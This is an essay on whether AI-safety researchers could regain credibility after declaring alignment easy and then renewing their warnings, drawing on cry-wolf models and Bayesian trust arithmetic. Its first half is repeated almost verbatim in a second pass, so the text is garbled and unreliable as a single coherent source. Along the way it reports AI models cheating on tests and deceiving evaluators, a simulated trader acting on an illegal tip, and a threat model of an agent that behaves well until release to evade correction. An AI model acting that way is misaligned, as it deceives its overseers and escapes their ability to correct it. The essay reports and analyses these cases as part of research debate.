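# Would AI risk warnings be believed again after the field had declared alignment easy?

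## What standing down would mean and why it might cost credibility

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Researchers have warned since at least the 2010s that this work might fail, and that a system far more capable than people could then escape human control and, in the worst case, cause human extinction. Some in the field now think the problem is turning out to be easier than they had feared. If the field adopted that view, told the public so and moved on to other work, and the view later proved wrong, researchers would have to revive a warning they had withdrawn. They might find the public, funders and regulators much harder to persuade the second time. This has not happened, so most of the evidence comes from other cases, including the aftermath of the 2009 swine flu pandemic.

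### A false alarm and a false all-clear

In this scenario, researchers raise a public alarm about advanced AI, and governments, donors and newspapers respond to some degree. Later the researchers give an all-clear, a statement that the danger has passed or was never large. The field also stands down, meaning that it expresses less concern in public and its people and money go elsewhere. Then newer systems behave in ways the researchers had ruled out, and they raise the alarm again.

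A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by harm, and a false all-clear is a reassurance that later events contradict. Many false alarms are reasonable when they are issued. The usual test is the cost-loss ratio, which is the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it prevents. The precaution is worth taking whenever the probability of harm is higher than that ratio. If a precaution costs $1 million and prevents a loss of $100 million, the ratio is 0.01, so a forecaster who sees a 10% chance of the loss should issue a warning, even though nothing will happen nine times out of ten.

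When the field stands down, its original warning looks like a false alarm. If the danger later proves real, the warning was right and the reassurance was the mistake. But a listener who hears the renewed warning can't know that yet. She has heard the same people say that AI is dangerous, then that it isn't, then that it is, so she knows they have been wrong at least once.

If the field declared alignment easy and later warned of danger again, it would probably lose credibility, meaning how much a listener's beliefs change when a given source speaks. Part of the loss would be a cry-wolf effect, a weaker response to a warning because no harm followed earlier ones. Meteorologists issue hundreds of warnings, so they can measure their record with the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no event followed. AI researchers have given more or less one long warning, about an event with no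 precedent, so listeners have no such record to consult. The false all-clear would also do separate damage by suggesting that the researchers cannot tell a safe system from a dangerous one.

The field might not lose credibility, though. Researchers who gave up their own jobs and grants by standing down would have shown that they report good news when they think they have it. Someone who had suspected them of issuing warnings to create work for themselves might trust them more afterwards.

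Small versions of these reversals have already happened. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, recalls that several new models in early 2025 were cheating on tests and deceiving their evaluators. He was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it, but the memo "didn't age well" because developers found that fairly simple changes to training removed much of the behaviour. It was a false alarm in the sense above, though it is hard to call it a mistake. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) makes the opposite correction, raising the estimate of 3.38% for the chance of an AI catastrophe that Robins had published just over a year before. A field that raised its estimate would risk more than one writer does, because budgets and laws would already have followed the lower figure.

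### Who thinks alignment is easy

Easy alignment is the hypothesis that ordinary training methods, with modest additions, are enough to align even very capable systems. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) uses Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which runs from trivial through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to P versus NP, an open problem in mathematics. If alignment is at the steam-engine level, developers only have to find visible faults and train them away. Most of the disagreement is about very capable systems, because hardly anyone in this argument thinks that today's models are badly misaligned.

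Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope defended the optimistic view in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". Byrnes (2023), who was much more pessimistic, reports in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, "a tail risk worth considering". The field did not exclude people with this view. In September 2023, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has paid for much AI safety research, gave Pope a $50,000 first prize, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. His winning essay argued against the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI system's abilities suddenly spread to new domains while its behaviour departs from human values.

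Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) describes two arguments that have won converts since then. The first is that language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they pick up a working grasp of human values before anyone tries to instil them. The second is that progress has come in small increments, so developers can correct one model's mistakes in the next. Researchers had once expected to need the right answer on the first attempt.

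Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the research groups FAR.AI and Redwood Research, made the fullest recent case in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025). Much of it reinterprets experiments that others had taken as bad news. In one, a model playing a stock trader receives an illegal tip, comes under pressure from its managers and makes the trade. Garriga-Alonso thinks the model correctly guessed what the managers wanted, and notes that strongly worded instructions could push the rate of misconduct close to 0% or 100%. He also cites work by Cundy and Gleave, who trained a simple lie detector on a model's internal activity and then rewarded the model for passing it. Lies fell from 25% to 5%, and the model did not learn to fool the detector. He expects developers to use each aligned model to help align the next.

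He concludes that existing tools "will probably suffice", though he says he is not fully convinced, and he lists causes that deserve the freed effort, including factory farming and the welfare of digital minds. He himself stood down that December, leaving his safety job and telling Transformer there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. His mentor profile at the MATS training programme, *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, makes the narrower claim that alignment is "basically solved" for current models and that some risk remains from future ones.

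David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, moved further. In January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment. He explained why in *Dialogue* (2026), a written debate with a sceptical acquaintance. He accepts that a system can in principle be strategically brilliant and morally empty, but says that in practice the most efficient route to strategic ability seems to involve learning nearly all human concepts, including goodness, and making them more coherent. The sceptic answered that models give contradictory moral advice depending on how people phrase the question, and worried that Dalrymple's confidence had grown through long conversations with the models themselves. Dalrymple conceded that he would once have found this very suspicious.

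### Why others disagree

Hubinger, who runs alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, accepts most of the optimists' description. He calls most current language models "pretty well aligned", but denies that this is much evidence about later ones. He thinks developers have so far met only the easy version of each alignment problem. People can still read and judge what today's models do, so overseers have not yet had to supervise anything smarter than themselves. Models have misbehaved, sometimes seriously, but they tend to write out their bad reasoning in plain words that researchers can find.

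At the start of 2024, Hubinger listed three ways in which training might produce a model with bad goals and estimated the probability that each would prove catastrophic. He gave 5–10% to learning from text alone, which he has since lowered to 1–5%, and 10–15% to later training bringing out a malicious character latent in the text. He gave the highest probability, 20–25%, to heavy training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. Such tasks reward gathering money and influence, and enough training on them may produce an agent with long-term goals of its own. That agent would do best by behaving well until its developers release it. Once it behaves this way, it scores perfectly in training, so training no longer corrects its goals, which could be anything. Hubinger wrote that, as of November 2025, developers had done so little training of this kind that its good record was almost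 no evidence of its safety.

Much of the dispute is about whether people will notice and survive a failure in a more capable system. Garriga-Alonso thinks they can fail many times and learn, since no single new model will be far enough ahead to seize control. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* disagrees, arguing that if people get it wrong with a powerful enough system, nobody will be left to retrain it. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* (2026) grants that current models inspire trust, but attributes most of that trust to their being too weak to seize power if they tried. Even Leike, an optimist, says that researchers are working "on easy mode" until models become superhuman.

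If the field is wrong that alignment is easy, the proof will probably come from systems whose work people can no longer check. Researchers would then be renewing their warnings late, with evidence that outsiders find hard to judge and little time to win back trust.

### Who would be giving the all-clear

The field as a whole has never declared alignment easy. It came closest in the winter of 2025–26, but even then Leike, who called himself more optimistic than ever, wrote in his title that the problem was not solved. By late 2026 the prominent statements were more pessimistic. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center and a board member of OpenAI's foundation, saw a high risk of AI taking control within three years. In September, Hubinger had put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade above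 10%. HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem* summarises an Axios story based on interviews with more than twenty people. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, it reports, increasingly feared that their most advanced models might never be safe to release, although some researchers still expected to solve the technical problems.

Hubinger said in 2025 that current models were well aligned, and in 2026 he put the chance of extinction at more than one in ten. The statements are consistent, because the first is about present systems and the second is about future ones. But a reader who saw only the headlines could easily take the first as an all-clear and the second as a reversal. The field could therefore lose some of the credibility it would lose after a false all-clear, even if it never issued one.

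"The field" is also a loose term. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies, not the two sides many readers expect. Some of those voices would never join a declaration that alignment is easy. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the most pessimistic groups, says in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that building superintelligent AI with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". Others never joined in the warnings, including Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who has long called the danger of an AI takeover overblown.

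If, say, the large companies' safety teams led a stand-down, MIRI could truthfully say afterward that it had never changed its mind. I doubt this would be enough to make the warning credible.

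## What standing down would mean and why it might cost credibility

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Researchers have warned since at least the 2010s that this work might fail, and that a system far more capable than people could then escape human control and, in the worst case, cause human extinction. Some of their colleagues now think the problem is turning out to be easier than they had feared. If the field adopted that view, told the public and moved on to other work, and then turned out to be wrong, the same researchers would have to renew a warning they had withdrawn. They might find the public, funders and regulators much harder to persuade the second time. This has not happened, so most of the evidence comes from other cases, including the aftermath of the 2009 swine flu pandemic.

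### A false alarm and a false all-clear

In this scenario, researchers publicly raise an alarm about advanced AI, and governments, donors and newspapers respond to some degree. Later the researchers give an all-clear, saying that the danger has passed or was never large. The field also stands down, meaning that it expresses less concern in public and its people and money go elsewhere. Then newer systems behave in ways that the researchers had ruled out in the all-clear, and they raise the alarm again.

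A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by harm. Many false alarms are reasonable when they are given. A precaution is usually judged worth taking if the probability of harm is higher than the cost-loss ratio, which is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents. If a $1 million precaution prevents a $100 million loss, the ratio is 0.01. A forecaster who sees a 10% chance of that loss should give a warning, even though nothing will happen nine times out of ten. A false all-clear is a reassurance that later events contradict.

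When the field stands down, its original warning looks like a false alarm. If the danger then turns out to be real, the warning was right and the reassurance was the mistake. But a listener who hears the renewed warning can't yet know which was wrong. She has heard "dangerous", "not dangerous" and then "dangerous" again from the same people, so she knows they have been wrong at least once.

Standing down would probably reduce the field's credibility, meaning how far a listener's belief moves when a given source speaks. Part of the loss would be a cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to a warning because no harm followed earlier ones. Meteorologists issue hundreds of warnings, so they can measure their record with the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no event followed. AI researchers have issued more or less one long warning, about an event with no precedent, so listeners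 have no such record to consult. Wrongly declaring alignment easy would do separate damage, because it would suggest that the researchers cannot tell a safe system from a dangerous one.

Standing down might not reduce the field's credibility, though. Researchers who gave up their own jobs and grants by standing down would have shown that they report good news when they think they have it. A listener who had suspected them of exaggerating the risk to create demand for their work might trust them more afterwards.

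Small versions of these reversals have already happened. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, recalls one in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). During 2025 several new models were cheating on tests and deceiving their evaluators, and he was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it. The memo "didn't age well", in his words, because fairly simple changes to training turned out to remove much of the behaviour. The memo was a false alarm in the sense above, though it is hard to call it a mistake. Robins (2026), *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, makes the opposite correction, raising an estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from the 3.38% Robins had published just over a year before. Such a revision would be harder for a whole field than for one writer, because budgets and laws would already have followed the lower figure.

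### Who thinks alignment is easy

Easy alignment is the hypothesis that ordinary training methods, with modest additions, are enough to align even very capable systems. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) uses Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which runs from trivial through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to P versus NP, an open problem in mathematics. If alignment is about as hard as the steam engine, developers only have to find visible faults and train them away. Most of the disagreement is about whether ordinary methods would be enough for very capable systems.

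Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope defended the optimistic view in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". Byrnes (2023), who was much more pessimistic, reports in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, "a tail risk worth considering". The field did not exclude such optimists. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much AI safety research, gave Pope a $50,000 first prize in September 2023, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. His winning essay attacked the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI system's abilities suddenly spread to new domains while its behaviour departs from human values.

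Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) describes two arguments that have persuaded people since then. The first is that language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they pick up a working grasp of human values before anyone tries to instil them. The second is that progress has come in small steps, so developers can make mistakes on one model and correct them on the next. Many researchers had expected to have to get alignment right on the first attempt.

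Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the research groups FAR.AI and Redwood Research, made a detailed case in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025). Much of it reinterprets experiments that others had taken as bad news. In one, a model playing a stock trader receives an illegal tip and, under pressure from its managers, trades on it. Garriga-Alonso thinks the model had correctly guessed what the managers wanted, and notes that strongly worded instructions could push the rate of misconduct close to 0% or close to 100%. He also cites work by Cundy and Gleave, who built a simple lie detector that reads a model's internal activity and then trained the model against it. Lies fell from 25% to 5%, and the detector kept working. He expects developers to use each aligned model to help align the next one.

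Adrià Garriga-Alonso concludes that existing tools "will probably suffice", though he says he is not fully convinced, and he lists other causes that deserve the effort, including factory farming and the welfare of digital minds. He quit his safety job that December because, as Transformer reports, he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. This is a stand-down by one person. His mentor profile at the MATS training programme makes a narrower claim, that alignment is "basically solved" for current models and that future ones still pose some risk.

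David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, made a bigger public revision in January 2026, when he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment. He gave his reasons in *Dialogue* (2026), a written debate with a sceptical acquaintance. He says strategic ability and moral ability can exist separately in principle, but in practice the most efficient route to strategic ability seems to involve learning nearly all human concepts, including goodness, and making them more coherent. The sceptic answered that models give contradictory moral advice depending on how people phrase the question. He was also wary that Dalrymple had regained his confidence by talking to the models themselves. Dalrymple conceded that he would have found this very suspicious in 2024.

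### Why others disagree

Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, accepts much of the optimists' description and calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". But he denies that this tells us much about later models. People can still read and judge what today's models do, so overseers have not yet had to supervise anything smarter than themselves. Models have misbehaved, sometimes seriously, but they have written out their bad reasoning in plain words that researchers can find. He thinks developers have so far met only the easy version of each problem.

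At the start of 2024, Hubinger listed three ways in which training might produce a model with bad goals, and estimated the probability that each would prove catastrophic. He gave 5–10% to learning from text alone, which he has since lowered to 1–5%, and 10–15% to later training bringing out a malicious character latent in the text. He gave the highest probability, 20–25%, to heavy training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. These tasks reward gathering money and influence, so enough training on them may produce an agent with long-term goals of its own. Such an agent does best by behaving well until its developers release it. Because this behaviour already earns the highest reward, training no longer corrects the goals behind it, and those goals can change in any direction. In November 2025, Hubinger wrote that developers had so far done too little training of this kind to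 have really encountered the problem.

Much of the dispute is about whether people will notice a failure in a more capable system and survive it. Garriga-Alonso thinks they can fail many times and learn, since no single new model will be far enough ahead to seize control. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* argues instead that if people get it wrong with a powerful enough system, nobody will be left to retrain it. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* (2026) accepts that current models inspire trust but attributes most of this trust to their weakness, because they could not seize power if they tried. Leike, an optimist, still says that researchers are working "on easy mode" until models become superhuman.

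If the field declares alignment easy and is wrong, the proof may well come from AI systems whose work people can no longer check. Researchers would then be renewing their warnings late, with evidence that outsiders find hard to judge and little time to win back trust.

### Who would be giving the all-clear

The field has never declared alignment easy. Optimism was noticeable in the winter of 2025–26, but even then Leike, who was more hopeful than he had ever been, chose a title saying that the problem was not solved. By late 2026 prominent researchers sounded much more pessimistic. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center and a board member of OpenAI's foundation, saw a high risk of AI taking control within three years. In September, Hubinger had put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade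 above 10%. HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem* summarises an Axios story, based on conversations with more than twenty people, which reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared their most advanced models might never be safe to release, although some researchers still expected to solve the technical problems.

In 2025 Hubinger said current models were mostly well aligned, and in 2026 he put the chance of extinction at more than one in ten. The statements are consistent, because the first is about present systems and the second is about future ones, but a reader who saw only the headlines could easily take them for an all-clear and a reversal. The field could therefore lose some of the credibility it would lose by issuing a false all-clear, even if it never issues one.

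"The field" is also a loose term. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than two sides. Some of those voices would be very unlikely to join in declaring alignment easy. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the most pessimistic groups, says in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that building superintelligent AI with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". Others never joined in the warnings. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that people overstate the risk of an AI takeover.

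After a stand-down led by, say, the large companies' safety teams, MIRI could truthfully say that it had never changed its mind, but this would probably not make a new warning credible. Few listeners keep track of which researcher said what, and those who do may reason that MIRI would have gone on warning whatever the evidence. One group's conduct can also affect whether people believe the others. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) accepts that an AI takeover is plausible, but complains that MIRI's near-certainty about it "has reduced the credibility of the issue". If overconfident alarm can do that, overconfident reassurance from another group presumably can too.

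### Attention, money, trust and people

A loss of credibility could show up in public attention, funding or regulators' trust, and these would not necessarily change together. Public attention might return within days of a visible accident, whatever researchers had said before. Funding depends on far fewer people, at foundations, government agencies and the AI companies. They can follow a technical argument, but by the time the warnings resume they will have promised the money to something else. Regulators who trust researchers are willing to impose costs on companies because the researchers say the danger is real. They have to defend that choice against the companies' lawyers, who would certainly quote the earlier claim that alignment was easy. Late 2026 already offers an example of attention without binding rules. TVW reports that concern about frontier models was spreading while President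 Trump signed orders limiting state regulation and chose voluntary screening of new models over an industry-wide mandate.

Besides credibility, the field would lose staff and skills in a stand-down. Even if everyone believed a renewed warning immediately, the teams would already have scattered, and someone would have to rebuild the tests and train new people. The number of people leaving could be large for such a small field. A commenter on *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* wrote that hundreds of people's career decisions, including the commenter's own, depended on the argument being discussed there.

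If the field loses research capacity, it can lose credibility too. Hubinger wants researchers to build "model organisms", models with deliberately planted faults, partly because they help convince the rest of the world that the hard problems are real. A field that had stopped building them would have a weaker case when it tried to warn people again. Standing down could even help make the all-clear false. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, and has written that political will and serious investment could bring existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. If he is right, a forecast that assumes continued work would no longer hold if people left the field because of it.

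AI tools might help a depleted field recover faster than would be expected from its headcount. Leike reports that Anthropic's coding assistant now writes almost all of his team's research code, and that alignment managers in an informal poll would have given up 10–25% of their staff to keep such tools. But the renewed alarm would be about models of this same kind, so researchers would have to decide how much work to give to models they had just concluded they could not trust.

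## How a listener should revise trust after an alarm and an all-clear

A listener who hears an alarm, then an all-clear, then another alarm has to decide how much to believe the second alarm. She can use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief on new evidence. She lists the possible explanations of how the source behaves, works out how likely the new evidence would be if each were true, and shifts her belief towards the explanations that make it more likely. The numbers in the example below are illustrative and are not estimates for AI researchers.

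### One false alarm

Suppose the listener thinks there is a 70% chance that the source tracks the evidence, warning with probability 0.9 if there is danger and 0.2 if there is none. She thinks there is a 30% chance that it is alarmist, warning with probability 0.8 either way. The source warns, and no harm follows.

A tracking source gives a false alarm with probability 0.2 and an alarmist with probability 0.8, so an alarmist is four times as likely to give one. Before the alarm, the listener's odds that the source was tracking were 7 to 3, or 70%. Bayes' rule divides those odds by four, so one false alarm lowers her trust to 7 to 12, or about 37%.

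The next alarm should still raise the listener's estimate of danger, but by less. Suppose the base rate of danger is 10%. Before the false alarm, when her trust was 70%, she would have expected warnings in 87% of dangerous cases (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8) and 38% of safe ones. In 1,000 cases, that means 87 warnings from the 100 dangerous cases and 342 from the 900 safe ones, so about 20% of warnings would be correct. After the false alarm, her trust is 37%, and the same calculation gives 14%.

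Further false alarms lower her trust quickly, to 13% after two and 4% after three. But her estimate of the danger after a new alarm never drops below the base rate of 10%, because an alarmist's warning carries no information. Even a listener who is certain that the source is alarmist has no reason to take the warning as a sign of safety.

### What the all-clear adds

Now suppose the source withdraws its alarm. If there was no danger, a tracking source does this with probability 0.8 and an alarmist with probability 0.1. The chance of an alarm followed by a withdrawal is then 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for a tracking source and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for an alarmist. The listener's odds that the source is a tracking one therefore double to 14 to 3, and her trust rises from 70% before the alarm to 82% after the withdrawal. If the source instead refuses to withdraw, her trust falls to 11%, because an alarmist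 is far more likely to refuse.

These figures support the hope that a field could gain credibility by withdrawing its warning. But they depend on the assumptions that the all-clear was correct and that the listener was worried about alarmism.

Suppose instead that the danger proves real, and that the listener now gives a 30% chance that the source follows fashion, sounding alarmed when its colleagues are alarmed and relaxed when they relax. Such a source warns with probability 0.5 and then withdraws the warning with probability 0.5, whatever the facts, so it does both with probability 0.25. A tracking source warns of a real danger with probability 0.9 and then wrongly withdraws the warning with probability 0.1, so it does both with probability 0.09. Her trust therefore falls from 70% to 46%.

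The same arithmetic covers the other combinations. Trust starts at 70% in every case.

| What the listener suspects | False alarm, no word of an all-clear | Alarm, then a correct all-clear | Alarm, then a false all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source is alarmist | 37% | 82% | 72% |
| The source follows fashion | 48% | 60% | 46% |

A listener who suspects alarmism barely changes her view of the source after a false all-clear, and if anything trusts it slightly more, because an alarmist would hardly ever have said the danger was over. A listener who suspects the source of following fashion trusts it less even when both the alarm and the all-clear were reasonable, because she expects people who follow their colleagues to change position. How much trust a reversal loses therefore depends heavily on which of these explanations the listener already suspects. Critics who have long called AI researchers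 doom-mongers might be easier to win back than those who think the researchers follow one another.

The 46% applies to a listener who already knows that the danger was real, which she won't yet know when the researchers renew their alarm. If a listener suspects the source of following fashion, the base rate is 10%, and each of the source's statements counts as a separate look at the evidence, then the first alarm raises her estimate of the danger to 23%, the all-clear lowers it to 8%, and the renewed alarm raises it only to about 15%.

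Distrust explains only part of that shortfall. Even a listener who was certain that the source tracked the evidence would go from 33% after the first alarm to 6% after the all-clear, and then to only 22% after the second alarm. She would still count the all-clear as evidence, because the new alarm alone gives her no reason to discard it. For her to discard it, the researchers would have to explain what they had got wrong.

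### When lower trust changes the decision

Lower trust matters in practice only if it changes what someone does. Under the cost-loss rule, a precaution is worth taking when the probability of harm is above the cost-loss ratio, because the average loss from doing nothing is then larger than the cost of the precaution. Lower trust should therefore change the decision when it moves that probability from above the ratio to below it.

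In the example, a single false alarm lowered the danger implied by a new alarm from 20% to 14%. A precaution that costs 15% of the potential loss was therefore worth taking before the false alarm but is not now. One that costs 1% of the loss is still worth taking, because both figures are far above 1%. Much the same could be true of AI rules. Requiring tests of new models costs little compared with the harm it might prevent, so a regulator could reasonably do so on a warning from people she only half trusts. She would want much more confidence before halting the training of new models across a whole industry.

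The 1% case depends on the 10% base rate. If the listener had thought such dangers present in only 0.5% of cases, the false alarm would have lowered the figure from 1.1% to 0.7%, which is below the 1% threshold too. If AI researchers gave an all-clear by arguing that alignment is easy, people who accepted the argument would lower their base rate for AI danger as well as revise their trust in the researchers. They might keep the lower base rate long after the researchers had abandoned it, and this could do more harm than the loss of trust.

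Listeners ought to follow the rule too, but they may not. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply it to Aesop's villagers. In their example, responding to an alarm costs $60 (six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10), and failing to stop a wolf costs $600 (three sheep worth $200 each). The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to 90% of his alarms could then be false. The villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms. Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were.

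They then assume that the share of people who obey a warning rises with the threshold probability at which the forecaster issues it. In the simplest version, every forecast probability from 0 to 100% is equally common, and 60% of people obey a forecaster who warns at 60%. If precautions cost almost nothing, a forecaster following the ordinary rule would warn at almost any probability, but hardly anyone would then obey. The benefit of warning at threshold t is proportional to t × (1 − t²), where t is the share who obey and 1 − t² is proportional to the losses that the warnings cover. This benefit is greatest when t is 1/√3, or about 58%. The UK's Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather.

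In a more general version of the model, the best threshold for issuing a warning can be about 30% when the cost-loss ratio is 0.01 and false alarms only mildly put listeners off. That is thirty times the threshold under the ordinary rule, and waiting for that much confidence cuts the expected cost by more than half.

Saving one's credibility gains that much only where forecasters often have confident forecasts to give. Where confident forecasts are rare and listeners are very intolerant, Roulston and Smith find that raising the threshold saves less than 5%. Warnings of an AI catastrophe are probably closer to this case, since few researchers can expect to be highly confident of an unprecedented event before it happens. If they kept quiet until they were sure, they would protect their reputation but prevent very little harm.

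Roulston and Smith prefer that forecasters state a probability and leave the decision to the user. In the laboratory game reported in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate* (2018), Bolton and Katok found that flat recommendations were more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect than stated probabilities.

### How many false alarms a large danger justifies

Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, applies the cost-loss rule in a post on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than responding to a false alarm, she argues, it is worth responding to up to 99 false alarms to stop one attack. If each response costs $1 and losing the flock costs $100, responding to 99 false alarms and one real attack costs the same as losing the flock.

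The boy in the fable was lying, but Grace thinks people now use "crying wolf" for any alarm that comes to nothing, even an honest one. Several people have asked her whether AI safety researchers cried wolf about some earlier GPT model. She knows of nobody who did, but she regrets rushing to say so, because the denial implies that a single unfulfilled warning would be shameful. She worries that people who see real risks from AI keep quiet to avoid using up the movement's one chance. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) partly supports this worry. It reports ten studies in which people hesitated to warn of unlikely large-scale risks because they feared blame.

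Grace recognizes that her argument could excuse any number of alarms. When someone warns of a 5% chance, usually nothing happens, whether the warning is sincere or made up. She proposes keeping detailed records of what people and movements predict, and scoring them. The central AI warning cannot supply such a record, but smaller claims could, such as whether the next generation of models will cheat on tests. A field that had published many of those could cite its record after a reversal. One reply to the LessWrong copy of her post, *how much should the ideal person cry wolf*, suggests that warners have an incentive to give no timetable, so that nobody can prove them wrong. Another reply counters that listeners treat such people as useless predictors from the start.

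A more serious objection in the same discussion is that the person who warns and the people who respond may stand to lose different amounts from a false alarm or a missed wolf. The shepherd may consider a missed wolf 100 times as bad as a false alarm, while his neighbours consider it only 10 times as bad. He would then be justified in raising a twentieth false alarm, and they would be justified in ignoring the twenty-first alarm, even if the wolf is real. Researchers who fear extinction and a finance ministry that fears losing an industry could easily differ by this much.

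Policymakers also have limited attention. The World Economic Forum's *How to get better at making warnings* (2021) advises people who give warnings to acknowledge the "risk overload" that policymakers face, since each warner tends to forget how many other risks there are. Imagine a minister who receives fifty warnings a year and has staff to pursue ten. Pursuing one means giving up the best of those she turns away. Suppose that this is a warning of a different disaster, just as large and as cheap to prevent, with a probability of 15%. She would then pursue an AI warning that implies a 20% danger but not one that implies 14%, even though the precaution would be worth taking at 1%. A modest loss of trust can therefore push a warning off her list even when the loss should make no difference under the cost-loss rule applied to that warning alone.

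Busy listeners are also likely to miss some of what happened. In the example, a listener who notices the alarm and the absence of harm, but never hears about the withdrawal, ends at 37% trust, while an attentive listener ends at 82%. If a precaution works, the busy listener may notice only that no disaster happened and count a successful warning as a false one.

Grace is right that a single false alarm is little reason for shame, and her arithmetic is a good reason to warn when the precaution is easy and the listener has no other demands on their time. But it doesn't guarantee that people will still respond to the ninety-ninth alarm, or even the third.

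### Doubts about motive

The listener in the example wondered whether the source was good at judging danger. She might also wonder whether it shared her interests. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. Promises don't help, because a person with bad motives can make them too. In the model, people become credible by repeatedly giving information that turns out to be accurate and valuable.

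Bad motives can also produce good behaviour for a while. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes a model in which an adviser whose interests are opposed to the listener's sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it. According to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), advisers in such models usually build trust first, then destroy it by exploiting it. A long honest record is therefore less reassuring when the stakes suddenly rise, because that is when an adviser with bad motives gains most from exploiting it. Bénabou and Laroque extended the model to include advisers whose own information is unreliable. An honest adviser can then be wrong, so a single error no longer proves bad faith.

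The all-clear could look like this kind of exploitation. Many alignment researchers work for AI companies, which would profit if people generally believed their products were safe. A suspicious listener might think the companies' safety teams had spent years building a reputation for candour and then used it to reassure the public just before a valuable release. Suppose she gives this explanation a 30% probability, and thinks such a source would warn of a real danger with probability 0.9 and then withdraw the warning with probability 0.9 once its employer needed it withdrawn. Once the danger proves real, her trust falls from 70% to 21%, which is much worse than anything in the table.

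But this listener should still take the renewed alarm seriously. Researchers serving their employer's interests would have no reason to raise it, so the alarm is evidence that the researchers raising it are honest. She would discount their next reassurance much more heavily. Trust can fall a long way for one kind of statement and much less for another, and a single percentage can't show this difference.

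In Morris's model, an adviser receives imperfect information and reports it to a decision-maker, who knows that she may share his aims or may always want to push him in the same direction. Reports in that direction always lower her reputation, even when they prove correct, because a biased adviser gives them more often. In the example, a correct alarm raises trust only because the alarmist warns of real dangers slightly less often than a tracking source does. If the alarmist warned of every real danger, a correct alarm would lower the listener's trust from 70% to 68%.

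In Morris's model, an honest adviser who wants people to listen to her in future may hold back a true report for fear that it would make her look biased. If she cares enough about her reputation, her reports carry no information, and the decision-maker loses advice that both of them wanted him to have.

*Warning Against Recurring Risks* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang, 2020) finds a related distortion in a model of a public agency that warns repeatedly and wants people to respond to its later warnings too. The agency downplays threats when its reputation is low and sometimes exaggerates them when its reputation is high. It reports everything it knows only when its reputation is between the two. If AI researchers behaved like this after losing credibility, a listener would be wrong to take their silence or a mild warning as good news.

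### Why experts resist changing their stated view

Researchers who had declared alignment easy would also have to decide when to admit they were wrong. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, study a manager who makes investment decisions over time and wants to seem quick to learn. At first he overreacts to new information, because a bold move suggests that he knows something. Later he becomes too cautious and is unwilling to change his investments even when new information warrants it.

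The change comes from what observers can infer. A new manager has no past decisions to defend, so a big move doesn't hurt his reputation. Once he has a record, a big move implies that his earlier choices were bad, and observers conclude that he was never well informed. Prendergast and Stole's model doesn't require the manager to be vain or stubborn, only to care what others think of his competence.

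On this account, researchers who had said little before could give the all-clear most easily, while those who had led it would find it hardest to take back. Those leaders would be inclined to explain away the first signs of trouble, or to revise their estimates by amounts too small for anyone to call a reversal. The renewed alarm would then come later than the evidence justified.

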